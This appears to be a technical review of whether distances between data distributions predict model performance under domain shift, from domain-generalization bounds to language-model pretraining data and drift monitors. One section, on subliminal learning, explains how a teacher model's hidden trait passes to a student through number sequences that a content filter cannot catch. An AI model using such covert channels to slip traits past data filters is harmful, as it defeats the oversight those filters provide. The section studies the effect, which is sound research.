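Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, trained about 12,000 image classifiers on three collections, each divided into several environments. RotatedMNIST contains handwritten digits rotated by different angles, VLCS combines four older photograph collections, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each choice of training environments, they drew 100 random combinations of training settings, such as batch size and learning rate. They trained every classifier in the ordinary way, without aligning features, and tested it on environments left out of training.

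They first examined the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which limits target error to the sum of source error, the H-divergence and the joint error λ. They computed these terms in each network's feature space, using half the target data, and measured target error on the other half. They estimated the H-divergence with a classifier that separates source from target features, and used target labels to estimate λ. The bound's looseness is the sum of the three terms minus the actual target error.

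The joint error was mostly small, so one classifier could have labelled both source and target from the same features. The bounds were loose because the divergence was large, meaning those features made source and target easy to tell apart.

A tighter bound was not necessarily better for ranking the networks. On RotatedMNIST, one version of the bound was nearly exact, but its correlation with target error was 0.42, compared with 0.57 on VLCS. A loose bound would still give the correct ranking if it were too high by the same amount for every network.

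Vedantam and colleagues also recomputed the bound without λ, since anyone without target labels would have to leave it out.

| Divergence in the bound | ρ with target error, all three terms | ρ without λ |
|---|---|---|
| H-divergence | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| HΔH-divergence, single source | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| HΔH-divergence, several sources | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Most of the bound's predictive value came from the target labels used to compute λ. Source error alone had a correlation of 0.71, and adding the divergence with equal weight made the ranking much worse.

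They then tried measures with less theory behind them. The last two columns of the table below come from the formula α · source error + β · measure, with α and β fitted to the target errors of some of the networks.

| Measure | ρ alone | ρ with source error, one formula for all environments | ρ with source error, a new formula for each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.71 | – | – |
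| H-divergence | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Difference in means and covariances | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity of outputs to inputs | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Uncertainty of predictions on the target | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

MMD did better than the H-divergence in every column, but its 0.83 depends on values of α and β fitted to the environment in question, which someone facing a new target would not have. When one formula was used for all environments, MMD and source error together ranked the networks less well than source error alone. Vedantam and colleagues also chose the best-correlated version from each family of measures, which raises the reported correlation for every family. They present the results as leads for new theory and do not recommend any of the measures for practical use.

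### Separable features and small errors

A network can transfer well even if its source and target features are easy to tell apart, because its classifier may not use the features that differ. Suppose a network reduces each scan to two numbers, u and v. In the source data, u is normally distributed around 1 for positive cases and around −1 for negative cases, while v is normally distributed around 0 for both, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier labels a scan positive if u is above 0, and it mislabels 2.3% of scans.

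At the target, v is around 4 and u has the same distribution as before. A line halfway between v = 0 and v = 4 separates the hospitals almost perfectly, so the H-divergence is nearly at its maximum of 2. The error is still 2.3%, because the classifier uses only u. Vedantam and colleagues illustrate this case with a similar drawing.

The same picture can explain why MMD was the better predictor. A second network might have the same source features but target features that have moved by 8 in v and 0.5 in u.

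| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| H-divergence (0 to 2) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 5 | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| Target error | 2.3% | 8.0% |

Once a line separates the two sets of features almost perfectly, the H-divergence is near its maximum, so it cannot rank the networks. MMD keeps growing as the features move apart, at least up to a few bandwidths, and it ranks the networks correctly. It does so only because the harmful change in u came with a larger change in v. If the second network's features had moved by 8 in v and not at all in u, the MMD would still be 1.16, but the error would be 2.3%. The large divergences that Vedantam and colleagues measured are consistent with this explanation, but it remains a conjecture about their networks.

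### Source accuracy as a rival predictor

Few measures are better than source accuracy for ranking models. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures on 172 pairs of source and target datasets. Among the measures computed from the source dataset alone, classification error was the best predictor of target error. When other shifted datasets were available, accuracy on them was an even better predictor.

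The relation between source and target accuracy varied greatly from pair to pair. When the shift was from clip art to sketches, networks that were more accurate on the source were also more accurate on the target. From sketches to photographs, networks with nearly the same source accuracy differed widely on the target. From infographics to quick drawings, every network did badly on the target, however accurate it was on the source. Some pairs of wildlife cameras showed no clear pattern. Higher source accuracy did not systematically go with lower target accuracy in any of the pairs.

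A measure can therefore correlate with target error simply because it reflects how well training went. In the study by Vedantam and colleagues, the uncertainty of a network's predictions on its training data had a correlation of 0.60 with target error. But combining it with source error gave a correlation of 0.71, the same as source error alone, so it added no information about the shift.

The correlation between distance and performance also depends on whether performance is measured as error on the target or as the drop from source to target. Suppose one model has an error rate of 5% on the source and 15% on the target, while another has 30% and 35%. The first is better on the target, but its performance drops by twice as much. A distance can easily correlate with the drop but not with the target error, or the other way around. Models that do badly on the source also have less room to get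 worse, so a large distance can look harmless when they are tested.

### Ranking test sets for one model

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory et al., 2021) compared ways of estimating a classifier's accuracy on a new dataset without using labels from that dataset. It tested them on both synthetic shifts, such as added noise, and natural ones. Established distances between distributions, including the Fréchet distance and MMD, did not give reliable estimates. A simpler quantity, the difference of confidences, did better. This is the average probability the classifier gives its chosen label on the source data, minus the same average on the target data. If the average falls from 92% to 80%, accuracy has probably fallen by about 12 points. The method depends on confidence falling when accuracy falls, but classifiers are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

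In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) give that weakness as one of their reasons for looking at features instead. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10C, which contains the same kinds of photographs with artificial blur, noise and other corruptions. Two of the corrupted test sets had almost the same Fréchet distance from the training data, 223.4 and 224.0, but the network was right on 61% of one and 47% of the other. On two sets with MMD distances of 87.6 and 88.4, its accuracy was 67% and 48%. These pairs show that distance does not determine accuracy, even for one model. They are weak evidence about the overall correlation, because a distance can rank most test sets correctly and still produce a few such pairs.

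Xie and colleagues argue that a large gap between distributions need not mean low accuracy, because the classifier's output may not depend on the features that changed. They propose a Dispersion Score, which uses no source data. The method groups the target examples by the label the classifier gives them and finds the centre of each group in feature space. It then adds up the squared distances from these centres to the overall centre, weighting each by group size, and divides the sum by the number of classes minus one. The score is the logarithm of the result. Well-separated groups suggest that the classifier can still distinguish the classes.

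On CIFAR-10C, a straight-line fit on this score explained 97% of the variation in error between test sets, compared with 95% for a method that retrains the network for each test set. How tightly each group clusters around its centre did not predict accuracy. Like any measure computed without target labels, the score cannot detect concept shift.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial corruptions, which may be a poor guide to natural shifts. In a statistical analysis of their measures, Wenzel and colleagues found that performance on corrupted images varied with source performance, while much of the variation in performance on naturally shifted data was separate. Research on predicting performance has grown since Guillory's and Xie's papers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten prediction methods on 29 shifted datasets and supplies 1,444 trained models so that researchers can test new methods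 on the same cases.

### Ranking pairs of places

Satellite images provide many natural shifts, because buildings and landscapes look different around the world. Zhang, Klemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Performance Under Geographic Distribution Shifts*, trained a model on each of five continents to recognise 62 types of building and land use, then tested each model on the other four continents. They measured a relative version of the transfer gap. They took the imported model's accuracy, subtracted the accuracy of a local model trained on the target continent, and divided the difference by the local model's accuracy. The result is negative when the imported model is less accurate than the local one.

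Larger Wasserstein distances between image features were associated with larger losses, as were larger average distances between the features of individual images. The p-values were between 0.14 and 0.27, so correlations of this size would be unsurprising even if distance had no effect, though Zhang, Klemmer and colleagues call the correlation moderate. If they treated all 20 ordered pairs as separate observations, those p-values correspond to correlations of only about 0.26 to 0.34. Larger distances in miles were weakly associated with smaller losses.

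Transfer from Oceania to other continents was much harder than transfer to Oceania, although the distance is the same both ways. The researchers attribute this mainly to the amount of data, since Oceania had 4,040 training images and the Americas had 55,361. After fine-tuning on a few Oceanian images of each type, a model trained on images from the Americas did 6% better on Oceania than a model trained on all of Oceania's data.

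A follow-up, *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, April 2026), provides considerably stronger evidence that distance can be useful. It compares countries instead of continents and uses several datasets. It measures optimal transport distances between image or text features, and also between the outputs of GeoCLIP, a network that turns a latitude and longitude into a description of the place. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation between these distances and the relative transfer gap. In every case, larger distances went with larger losses.

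| Distance based on | Flickr photographs | Flickr captions | Satellite images | Photographs of everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image or text features | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Location, through GeoCLIP | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Distance on the globe | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

GeoCLIP uses only coordinates, yet it predicted transfer about as well as image features did, and better for the satellite images. This suggests that these distances partly reflect general similarities between countries, such as in climate and wealth, and not just the contents of the two datasets. Even the best correlation leaves much of the variation unexplained. A straight line through the points accounts for 56% of the variation for Flickr photographs but only 15% for everyday objects.

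As a more direct test, Zhang, Betti and colleagues also used the distances to choose training data. Limited to 2,000 Flickr photographs, they picked source countries whose combined data lay close to that of China, Brazil or the United States. Models trained on these photographs did better on the target country than models trained on photographs from randomly chosen countries. Their advantage over models trained on all the other countries was less consistent, and for the United States, adding more source countries lowered accuracy.

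The relative outcome depends partly on how accurate the home-trained model is. If an imported model is 10 points less accurate, the relative loss is 12.5% when the home-trained model scores 80%, but 50% when it scores 20%. Countries where the task is hard for all models can therefore have the largest relative losses, whatever the distance.

### Pooling easy and hard shifts

A strong correlation can come entirely from a difference between two groups of cases. Suppose three hospitals use the same make of scanner as the source, are at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the source, and have error rates of 10%, 12% and 10%. Three others use a different make, are at distances of 11, 12 and 13, and have error rates of 50%, 52% and 50%. The correlation between distance and error is 0.99 over all six hospitals but zero within each group, so distance would not help choose between hospitals with the same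 scanner. Recording the make of scanner would give the same information without measuring distance. Test sets built with several levels of corruption are prone to this problem, because any measure that responds to severity will correlate strongly with error on them.

*Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests the common assumption that similar robots can reuse each other's skills more easily. It compares descriptions of robot bodies rather than data distributions, so it is only an analogy for distances between distributions, but its checks apply to both. It measures transfer as the success rate of a policy that reuses parts trained on other robots, minus the success rate of the same network trained from scratch on the same few demonstrations.

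For 29 simulated robots, a predictor given 13 properties of each body, including its mass and number of joints, ranked the benefit of earlier training with a correlation of 0.76. This is weaker support for the assumption than it appears, because the predictor mostly identified which robots had room to improve. Knowing only whether the robot was an arm fixed to a base gave a correlation of 0.83, and among the 14 arms alone, the body properties predicted nothing reliably. Arms succeeded only about 12% of the time when trained from scratch and gained 39 points on average from earlier training, while walking robots succeeded about 62% of the time from scratch and gained almost nothing.

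Pooling results from different datasets can also hide correlations that exist within each one. Wenzel and colleagues found that calibration, which compares a model's predicted probabilities with how often it is right, had a strong positive correlation with target accuracy on wildlife images and a strong negative one on satellite images.

The robotics preprint shows the opposite problem, too little variation to predict. Across all 812 ordered pairs of different robots, reusing parts from a single source robot raised success by 0.8 percentage points on average, and the median gain was zero. The correlation between body distance and gain was 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.11. For a given target robot, success varied less across the 28 possible sources than chance alone would produce in 50 test runs, so no distance could have predicted the differences. The null result is sound, but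 it cannot show whether similarity matters where transfer between robots works. In a separate check on three arms, reusing parts from the same body raised success by 12 points, compared with 5 for parts from a different body, so the tests could detect a benefit when there was one.

### Few independent shifts

Seven robots form 42 ordered pairs, but the 42 results are not independent. If one robot is unusually hard to train, it lowers the results of all six pairs in which it is the target.

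The robotics preprint shows how much this can change a conclusion. On seven robots, a predictor based on the difference between two robots' bodies had a correlation of 0.28 with the gain, while one that used only the target robot's properties had a correlation of 0.58. The table gives 95% intervals, computed in three ways, for how much better the distance-based predictor did than the target-only one.

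| Treated as independent | 95% interval for the difference in correlation |
|---|---|
| The 42 pairs | −0.70 to −0.12 |
| The 7 target robots | −0.68 to 0.02 |
| The 7 robots, as source or target | −1.06 to 0.35 |

The distance appears significantly worse than the simple baseline when each pair counts as a separate observation. When each robot counts as one observation instead, it is unclear whether the distance is worse, though it still shows no sign of being better. The same caution applies to pairs of places. Five continents produce 20 ordered pairs but only ten different distances, and the 25 countries in the satellite data of Zhang, Betti and colleagues produce 600 pairs. A baseline that used only the target country would show how much of their correlation comes from countries that are hard for every model trained elsewhere.

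Testing more models does not solve this problem. Vedantam and colleagues tested 12,000 networks and obtained extremely small p-values, but all of their results came from three image collections. The study is much more informative about how networks differ on those shifts than about shifts in general.

The problem is most acute in Zhang, Zhang and Song (2026), in *Cross-Fusion Distance*. Their measure compares the spread of features within two groups with the spread of both groups together. For groups of equal size, with average variance σ² and a distance d between their means, it works out as

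CFD = log(1 + d²/4σ²)

The Cross-Fusion Distance is zero whenever two distributions have the same mean, even if they differ in other ways, but it is less affected by sampling noise than the Wasserstein distance. Zhang, Zhang and Song split one hospital's tissue images at random into two halves and compared the distance between the halves with the distance between two different hospitals. The distance between the halves was more than half the distance between the hospitals when measured with the Wasserstein distance, and about 0.2% of it when measured with the Cross-Fusion Distance.

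The study tested whether the Cross-Fusion Distance predicts failure on tissue images from three scanners, prepared in four ways, three of which reduce differences in colour and staining. It correlated each distance with the relative drop in performance from one scanner to another, averaged over two pairs of scanners. The reported correlations are 0.89 for the Cross-Fusion Distance, 0.81 for MMD and 0.74 for Wasserstein. Each is based on four points, one for each preparation, and with so few points a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. These results therefore can't establish that any of the three distances predicts the drop, or which predicts it best.

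The individual figures give no clear winner either.

| Preparation | Cross-Fusion Distance | MMD | Wasserstein | Hausdorff | Relative drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.66 | 36.9 | 37.9 | 35% |
| Macenko | 0.22 | 0.50 | 30.9 | 23.1 | 12% |
| StainFuser | 0.05 | 0.24 | 20.2 | 32.5 | 15% |
| LMC | 0.03 | 0.18 | 13.0 | 18.6 | 7% |

Zhang, Zhang and Song write that their measure, the Cross-Fusion Distance, preserves the correct order of severity, but it places StainFuser well below Macenko, although the drop was larger with StainFuser. MMD and Wasserstein also put these two in the wrong order. Only the Hausdorff distance, which depends on the single most isolated point, orders all four in the table correctly. Its reported correlation is 0.70, but the averaged figures give 0.88, the same as for the Cross-Fusion Distance. The reported values may come from the two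 scanner pairs before averaging. Either way, a different result for one preparation could reverse the ranking of the measures.

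## Language models: similarity of training data and performance

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. People then give it tasks that may look quite different, such as exam questions. The source P is the pretraining text, and the target Q is a set of test questions. Many researchers assumed that a model does better on tasks whose text resembles its pretraining data.

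### A test of the assumption in 2023

In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested this with three models. Pythia-6.9B was trained on the Pile, a large, mostly English text collection. T5 v1.1 XL was trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and Flan-T5 XL is a version of T5 trained further on more than 1,800 tasks.

The researchers first kept the task the same and changed the language. Pythia classified posts as coming from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science, without any worked examples ("zero-shot"). The researchers translated 1,000 English posts into other languages and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each version's token frequencies and the Pile's. English was closest to the Pile and gave the highest accuracy. When they translated only part of each post, accuracy tended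 to fall as the translated share grew. The same trend appeared on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. But among the other languages, KL divergence did not predict which had higher accuracy, so much of the relationship comes from the difference between English and the rest.

They then compared different tasks, using multiple-choice questions from BIG-bench Lite, a varied benchmark. Two of their six measures compare whole collections of text. KL divergence compares the frequencies of token pairs, and MAUVE compares distributions of embeddings (vectors that a neural network assigns to texts). Two others search the entire pretraining collection for the documents whose embeddings are closest to a question. The last two use perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with zero-shot accuracy, followed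 in brackets by the sign expected if similarity helps.

| Measure | Pythia-6.9B | T5 v1.1 XL | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, token pairs (−) | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| MAUVE (+) | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Similarity to the closest document (+) | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Similarity to the closest 1,000 documents (+) | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity of the question (−) | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
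| Perplexity of the right answer (−) | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

The study computed 30 correlations, including those from two further settings with worked examples. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, Yauney and colleagues required each p-value to be below 0.0017. No correlation met that standard, but this does not show that similarity is irrelevant. Judging by the p-values, the study used about 16 tasks, so a correlation needed a magnitude of roughly 0.7 to meet the standard, and the −0.67 for Flan-T5 only just fell short.

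The measures did not agree with each other either. Tasks that MAUVE rated as more similar to the pretraining text tended to be further from their closest documents, with correlations of −0.48 for C4 and −0.38 for the Pile, though neither is significant. Comparing single questions within a task removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but even then, the questions that Pythia answered correctly were not significantly closer to any document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong.

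Another experiment had Pythia classify the same forum posts by whether they were written in the morning or the afternoon, instead of by forum. The text was as similar to the Pile as before, but accuracy was at chance. No measure computed from the posts alone can distinguish the two tasks, because they differ only in their labels. However, the result does not show a large transfer gap. If the posts contain hardly any information about the time of writing, a model trained on thousands of them would also score near chance, and the gap would be close to zero.

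Yauney and colleagues tested no model with more than about 7 billion parameters. They left out the BIG-bench Lite tasks that required a written answer because Pythia and T5 scored zero on all of them. They note that similarity can have no visible effect when a model fails everywhere, and that the effect may be stronger above some model size. They also say that all their test sets may have been so close to the pretraining text that the remaining differences hardly mattered.

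### One task across 58 domains

Distances between domains predict performance better when the task is the same in every domain. In *Divergence-Based Domain Transferability for Zero-Shot Classification*, Pugantsov and McCreadie (2023) classified reviews as positive or negative across 42 Amazon product categories and 16 types of business on Yelp. For each domain, they trained a small add-on to the language model BERT, once with 1,000 reviews and once with 25,000, and tested each version on the other 57 domains, which gave 6,612 results. The table shows the rank correlations between the distances and the F1 score on the target domain.

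| Measure | 1,000 source reviews | 25,000 source reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences in word frequencies | −0.37 | −0.62 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies | −0.37 | −0.59 |
| Wasserstein distance between word frequencies | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| Cosine distance between BERT embeddings | −0.31 | −0.58 |
| Skewness of the target's word frequencies | −0.38 | −0.26 |

With 1,000 reviews, the baseline in the last row predicts the score as well as any distance in the table, even though it does not use the source. The distances may therefore partly reflect that some domains are hard for every imported model. With 25,000 reviews, three of the four distances are clearly better than this baseline, so they seem to carry information about the pair of source and target.

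Pugantsov and McCreadie also trained a model to predict the score from all their measures together, and used its predictions to decide which sources to try first. With 25,000 reviews per source, this found the best score after 24.9 hours of training instead of 42.4. However, the scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so choosing a bad source among these domains would have lowered the score only slightly. The researchers call this small variation the study's most pronounced limitation.

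### Replacing distances with overlap and complexity

Gao (2026) argues in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* that the usual divergences fail to explain transfer, and proposes two other quantities. The feature overlap rate is the average share of a target example's squared feature length that lies in the subspace spanned by the source features. Effective task complexity is the entropy of the cluster sizes when the target's features are grouped into clusters, so it is higher when there are more clusters and their sizes are more equal.

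The evidence comes from six transfers between English-language tasks, such as from detecting paraphrases to judging whether one sentence implies another. Gao reports that the two quantities together explain 83% of the variation in target risk, while each divergence alone explains at most 11%. But recomputing the share explained from the risks and measures the paper lists for each transfer gives very different results.

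| Measure | Share of variation explained, as reported | Recomputed from the six transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature overlap rate | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Effective task complexity | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| MMD | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Wasserstein-2 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

By these figures, the Wasserstein distance predicts risk almost as well as the new quantities, so these results don't justify abandoning it. Some of the complexity values are also impossible as defined. Gao sets the number of clusters to the number of labels, so a two-label task has two clusters and an entropy of at most 1 bit, but three of the four values for these tasks are between 1.04 and 1.18.

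The theorem's proof also has a gap. It replaces √(1 − overlap) in an upper bound with 1 − overlap, which is smaller, so the bound may not hold. For example, when the overlap is 0.75, √(1 − overlap) is 0.5 and 1 − overlap is 0.25. Neither quantity uses target labels, so neither can detect concept shift. Measuring overlap in a model's own features is sensible, but this paper does not show that it works better than measuring a distance.

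### Training data near a test question

A different approach asks how much training text lies close to each test question. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, estimate this density at a question x by averaging a kernel over the training examples:

density(x) = (1/n) · Σ k(x, xᵢ)

Here x and xᵢ are embeddings. The average density over all test questions estimates E[k(x, y)], the last term in the formula for MMD. The density for a single question therefore shows whether source data is sparse near that part of the target, which the MMD alone does not show.

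Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested whether density matters by varying it. They took 1,000 of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and had GPT-4 Turbo write three paraphrases of each. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B (trained it further) on about 100,000 other questions mixed with different numbers of these paraphrases, with or without exact copies of the 1,000 test questions.

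Accuracy on the leaked questions rose with the number of paraphrases, and it rose more when the exact copy was present. In a regression, an exact copy multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.9, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. Density, computed without using the model's answers, predicted the gain. This is good evidence that nearby training examples help, but the case is extreme because the added examples were versions of the test questions.

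In the opposite intervention, Kirchenbauer and colleagues removed all training questions on one broad subject at a time, between 2,000 and 4,000 questions each. Density fell as expected, but accuracy changed little and inconsistently, so the result was inconclusive. Removing the mathematics questions seemed to affect performance on biology most.

One study divided the Pile into 3.5 billion overlapping 50-word segments and measured Pythia-6.9B's perplexity on 10,000 of them. It compared perplexity with each segment's density, an average of its similarity to other segments. When density was computed from the 1,000 nearest neighbours, denser segments tended to have lower perplexity. When it was computed from a random sample of the Pile, the trend was slightly reversed. The study suggests that a text can be moderately similar to the whole dataset without being very similar to any particular part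 of it. For MMLU questions, nearest-neighbour density did not predict the perplexity of the question, but weakly predicted the perplexity of the right answer.

### Selecting pretraining data to match a task

Yauney and colleagues had suggested a more direct test, which was to pretrain models on text chosen to be more or less similar to a given task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, does this on a large scale. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), works in three steps:

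1. Embed the training examples of one or more benchmarks, together with 10 million documents from a web collection.
2. Let each benchmark example rank the documents by similarity, and score each document by the best rank it gets from any example.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict which documents score in the top tenth, then apply it to the whole collection and keep the best 10% of the text.

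The researchers trained more than 500 models. As in dataset condensation, two selections that differ in target risk also differ in transfer gap.

Selecting training data to target ten standard benchmarks matched the average accuracy of DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter, with 55% of the computation on one web collection and 40% on another. It needed about 21% of the computation required with unfiltered text. In a longer training run, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.5% with this method, compared with 64.8% with DCLM-Baseline and 63.3% without filtering.

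Control experiments showed that the result was not due to test questions leaking into the selected text, the most obvious alternative explanation. In shorter runs, selecting text with the benchmarks' training questions gave a score of 62.3%, compared with 62.4% when selecting it with the test questions. Removing web pages that overlapped with the test questions lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

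The researchers also targeted one benchmark at a time. The table shows the percentage accuracy on three of the ten benchmarks. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what pronouns refer to. Training on unfiltered text gave an average accuracy of 56.0 per cent.

| Text selected to resemble | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
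| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| WinoGrande | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

Each selection was best for its own target. The model trained on text resembling WinoGrande scored close to 25% on MMLU, about the same as guessing, and its average was below that of the model trained on unfiltered text. Targeting all ten benchmarks together also lowered performance on other tasks, but by less. That model scored 44.2% on 39 other benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for DCLM-Baseline. People who use a model may ask for things that neither set of benchmarks covers.

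The kind of similarity matters, which limits what a distance between data distributions could have predicted. Rewarding documents that were close to any one benchmark example gave 62.2%, while rewarding those with high average similarity to many examples gave 58.2%, barely two points above unfiltered text.

Second, how closely the training text should match the benchmarks depended on the amount of training computation. With 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, keeping only the top 3% of the text worked best, but with 10²³, keeping the top 30% did, even though that text resembles the benchmarks less.

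Similar training sets did not reliably produce similar models. The texts selected for the ten benchmarks and those selected for the 39 others matched on 47% of documents, but the resulting models had different strengths. The selection for the 39 others and DCLM-Baseline matched on only 32%, yet their models performed almost identically on both groups of benchmarks.

The researchers changed the data and compared the results at equal budgets, so their evidence that matching the data to the task can help is much stronger than a correlation. They tested only English text and did not check whether the gains persist after the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The gains varied widely between tasks. On the second web collection, matching cut the computation needed to about a tenth for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only to a little over half for WinoGrande.

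### Different traits from similar numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they call subliminal learning, in which training sets that a filter cannot tell apart give models different traits. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure and repeat it with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A "teacher" model is given a system prompt (a hidden instruction) saying that it loves cats, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

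The filter passes the numbers from both a cat-loving teacher and an ordinary one, but the two sets are not identical. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the effect disappears if training ignores the tokens on which the two teachers would make different predictions. The size of the difference between the sets depends on the measure. If each teacher always gives one fixed continuation for each prompt, and the two continuations differ in a single number, no example occurs in both sets and the total variation is 1, although the overall frequencies of the numbers could still be almost equal.

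Cloud and colleagues reported the effect for teachers and students that shared a starting model. A short calculation suggests why this matters. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ₀ + δ, where δ is small, and the student starts at θ₀. Let J contain the derivatives of the model's outputs on the training prompts with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, and a small gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The inner product of this move with δ is

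η · |Jδ|² ≥ 0

So the student's weights move towards the teacher's or stay the same, whatever the prompts are about. A student that starts from different weights has different derivatives, so its change in weights need not be related to δ. The calculation applies only loosely to the experiments by Nief and colleagues, because there the teacher's trait comes from an instruction rather than a change in its weights.

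Nief and colleagues show that the effect also depends heavily on the learner. They mostly used LoRA, a method that freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The rank r, which is the inner dimension of the matrices B and A, limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets the correction's size. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9%. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, and all students trained with its default system prompt.

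| LoRA rank | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 15.5% |

With the matching prompt, the rate rose to 50% at rank 32 and then fell. The effect disappeared when all the weights could change. The number sequences came from the same teacher throughout, so no measure of distance between training sets could have predicted these differences. Randomness in generating the numbers also mattered more than randomness in training, so two samples from the same teacher can pass on the trait to different degrees even though their underlying distributions are identical.

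Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings and context. That seems right for the open-weight models they tested, one of which, Llama 3.1, showed no subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues reported more consistent effects in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose the training method that service uses, so it is unknown whether the explanation also applies to those models.

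### Inputs outside both training sets

The transfer bound does not rule out such results, because it limits only the gap between the students' losses on number sequences, and neither training set contains questions about animals. A bound comparing number sequences with animal questions would be valid but uninformative, because the two do not overlap and their total variation would be 1.

A small difference in training data can lead to a large difference in a model's predictions. Suppose a model with one weight w predicts w·x. One training set has x = 0.01 with label 0, and another has x = 0.01 with label 0.01, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between them is 0.01. Training on the first gives w = 0, and training on the second gives w = 1. Each model is off by at most 0.01 on either training set, but at x = 100 the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 100.

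Two models trained on identical data can still behave differently on other inputs. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. The gradient for w₂ is then always zero, so gradient descent leaves w₂ at its starting value. If one model starts with w₂ = 0 and another with w₂ = 5, they can make the same predictions on the training data but differ by 5x₂ when x₂ is not zero.

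Chen and Selvan's value discrepancy covers inputs outside the training data, but computing it requires the two trained students, and anyone who has both can ask each one directly for its favourite animal.

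## Systems in use: input drift and performance

While a model is in use, its target distribution keeps changing as patients, scanners and diagnostic habits change from year to year, and its performance often declines. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found a decline over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, though it warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will get worse. Many operators therefore run a drift monitor, a program that compares recent inputs with older ones and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Where researchers also have labels, they can check whether the alarms coincided with declines in performance. Most such studies measure the performance drop, because measuring the transfer gap would require training a second model on the new data.

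### How a drift monitor works

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, monitored a classifier that looks for 14 findings in chest X-rays. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a reference sample of 500 images from one 30-day period.
2. Leave a gap of 30 days, so that the same patients are less likely to appear in both samples, and draw 500 images from a later 30-day period.
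3. Turn each image into a list of numbers, using 512 features from an autoencoder, the classifier's 14 outputs, or both.
4. Compute the MMD between the two sets of lists, and a p-value for it.
5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below 0.05, then move forward in time and repeat.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) compute the p-value by pooling 200 reference images and 200 recent ones, splitting them at random into two groups of 200, and recomputing the distance between the groups. They do this 999 times. If b of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the distance between the reference and recent images, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000.

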